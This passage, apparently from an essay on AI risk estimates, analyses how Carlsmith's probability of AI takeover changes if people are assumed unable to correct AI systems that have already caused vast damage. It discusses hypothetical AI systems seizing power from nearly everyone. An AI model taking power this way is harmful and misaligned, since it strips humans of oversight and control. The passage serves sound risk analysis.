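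| Carlsmith: about 5%, later more than 10% | Not a required step | People may respond to warnings and correct the problem |

Carlsmith's estimate is the most useful for measuring the effect of the no-intervention assumption, because he gives a number for it. His fifth premise is that AI systems that have already caused a trillion dollars of damage go on to take power from nearly everyone. He gave this a 40 per cent probability, since the world might "get its act together" first. He also recognised that it might fail to, because making an AI safe could cost extra money or reduce its abilities, which would put people who use safe AIs for defence at a disadvantage against less careful competitors.

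If nobody could correct the problem, the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise would rise to 100 per cent and his original total would rise from 5 to 13 per cent. If the chance of failing to correct it were half what he expected, at 20 per cent, the total would be 2.6 per cent. Assuming no intervention could have a larger effect, because his estimate for the fourth premise also depends partly on how people respond to earlier warnings. Raising that estimate to 100 per cent as well would give a total of 20 per cent, though some of his doubt about the fourth premise concerns how capable the systems would be rather than how people would respond.
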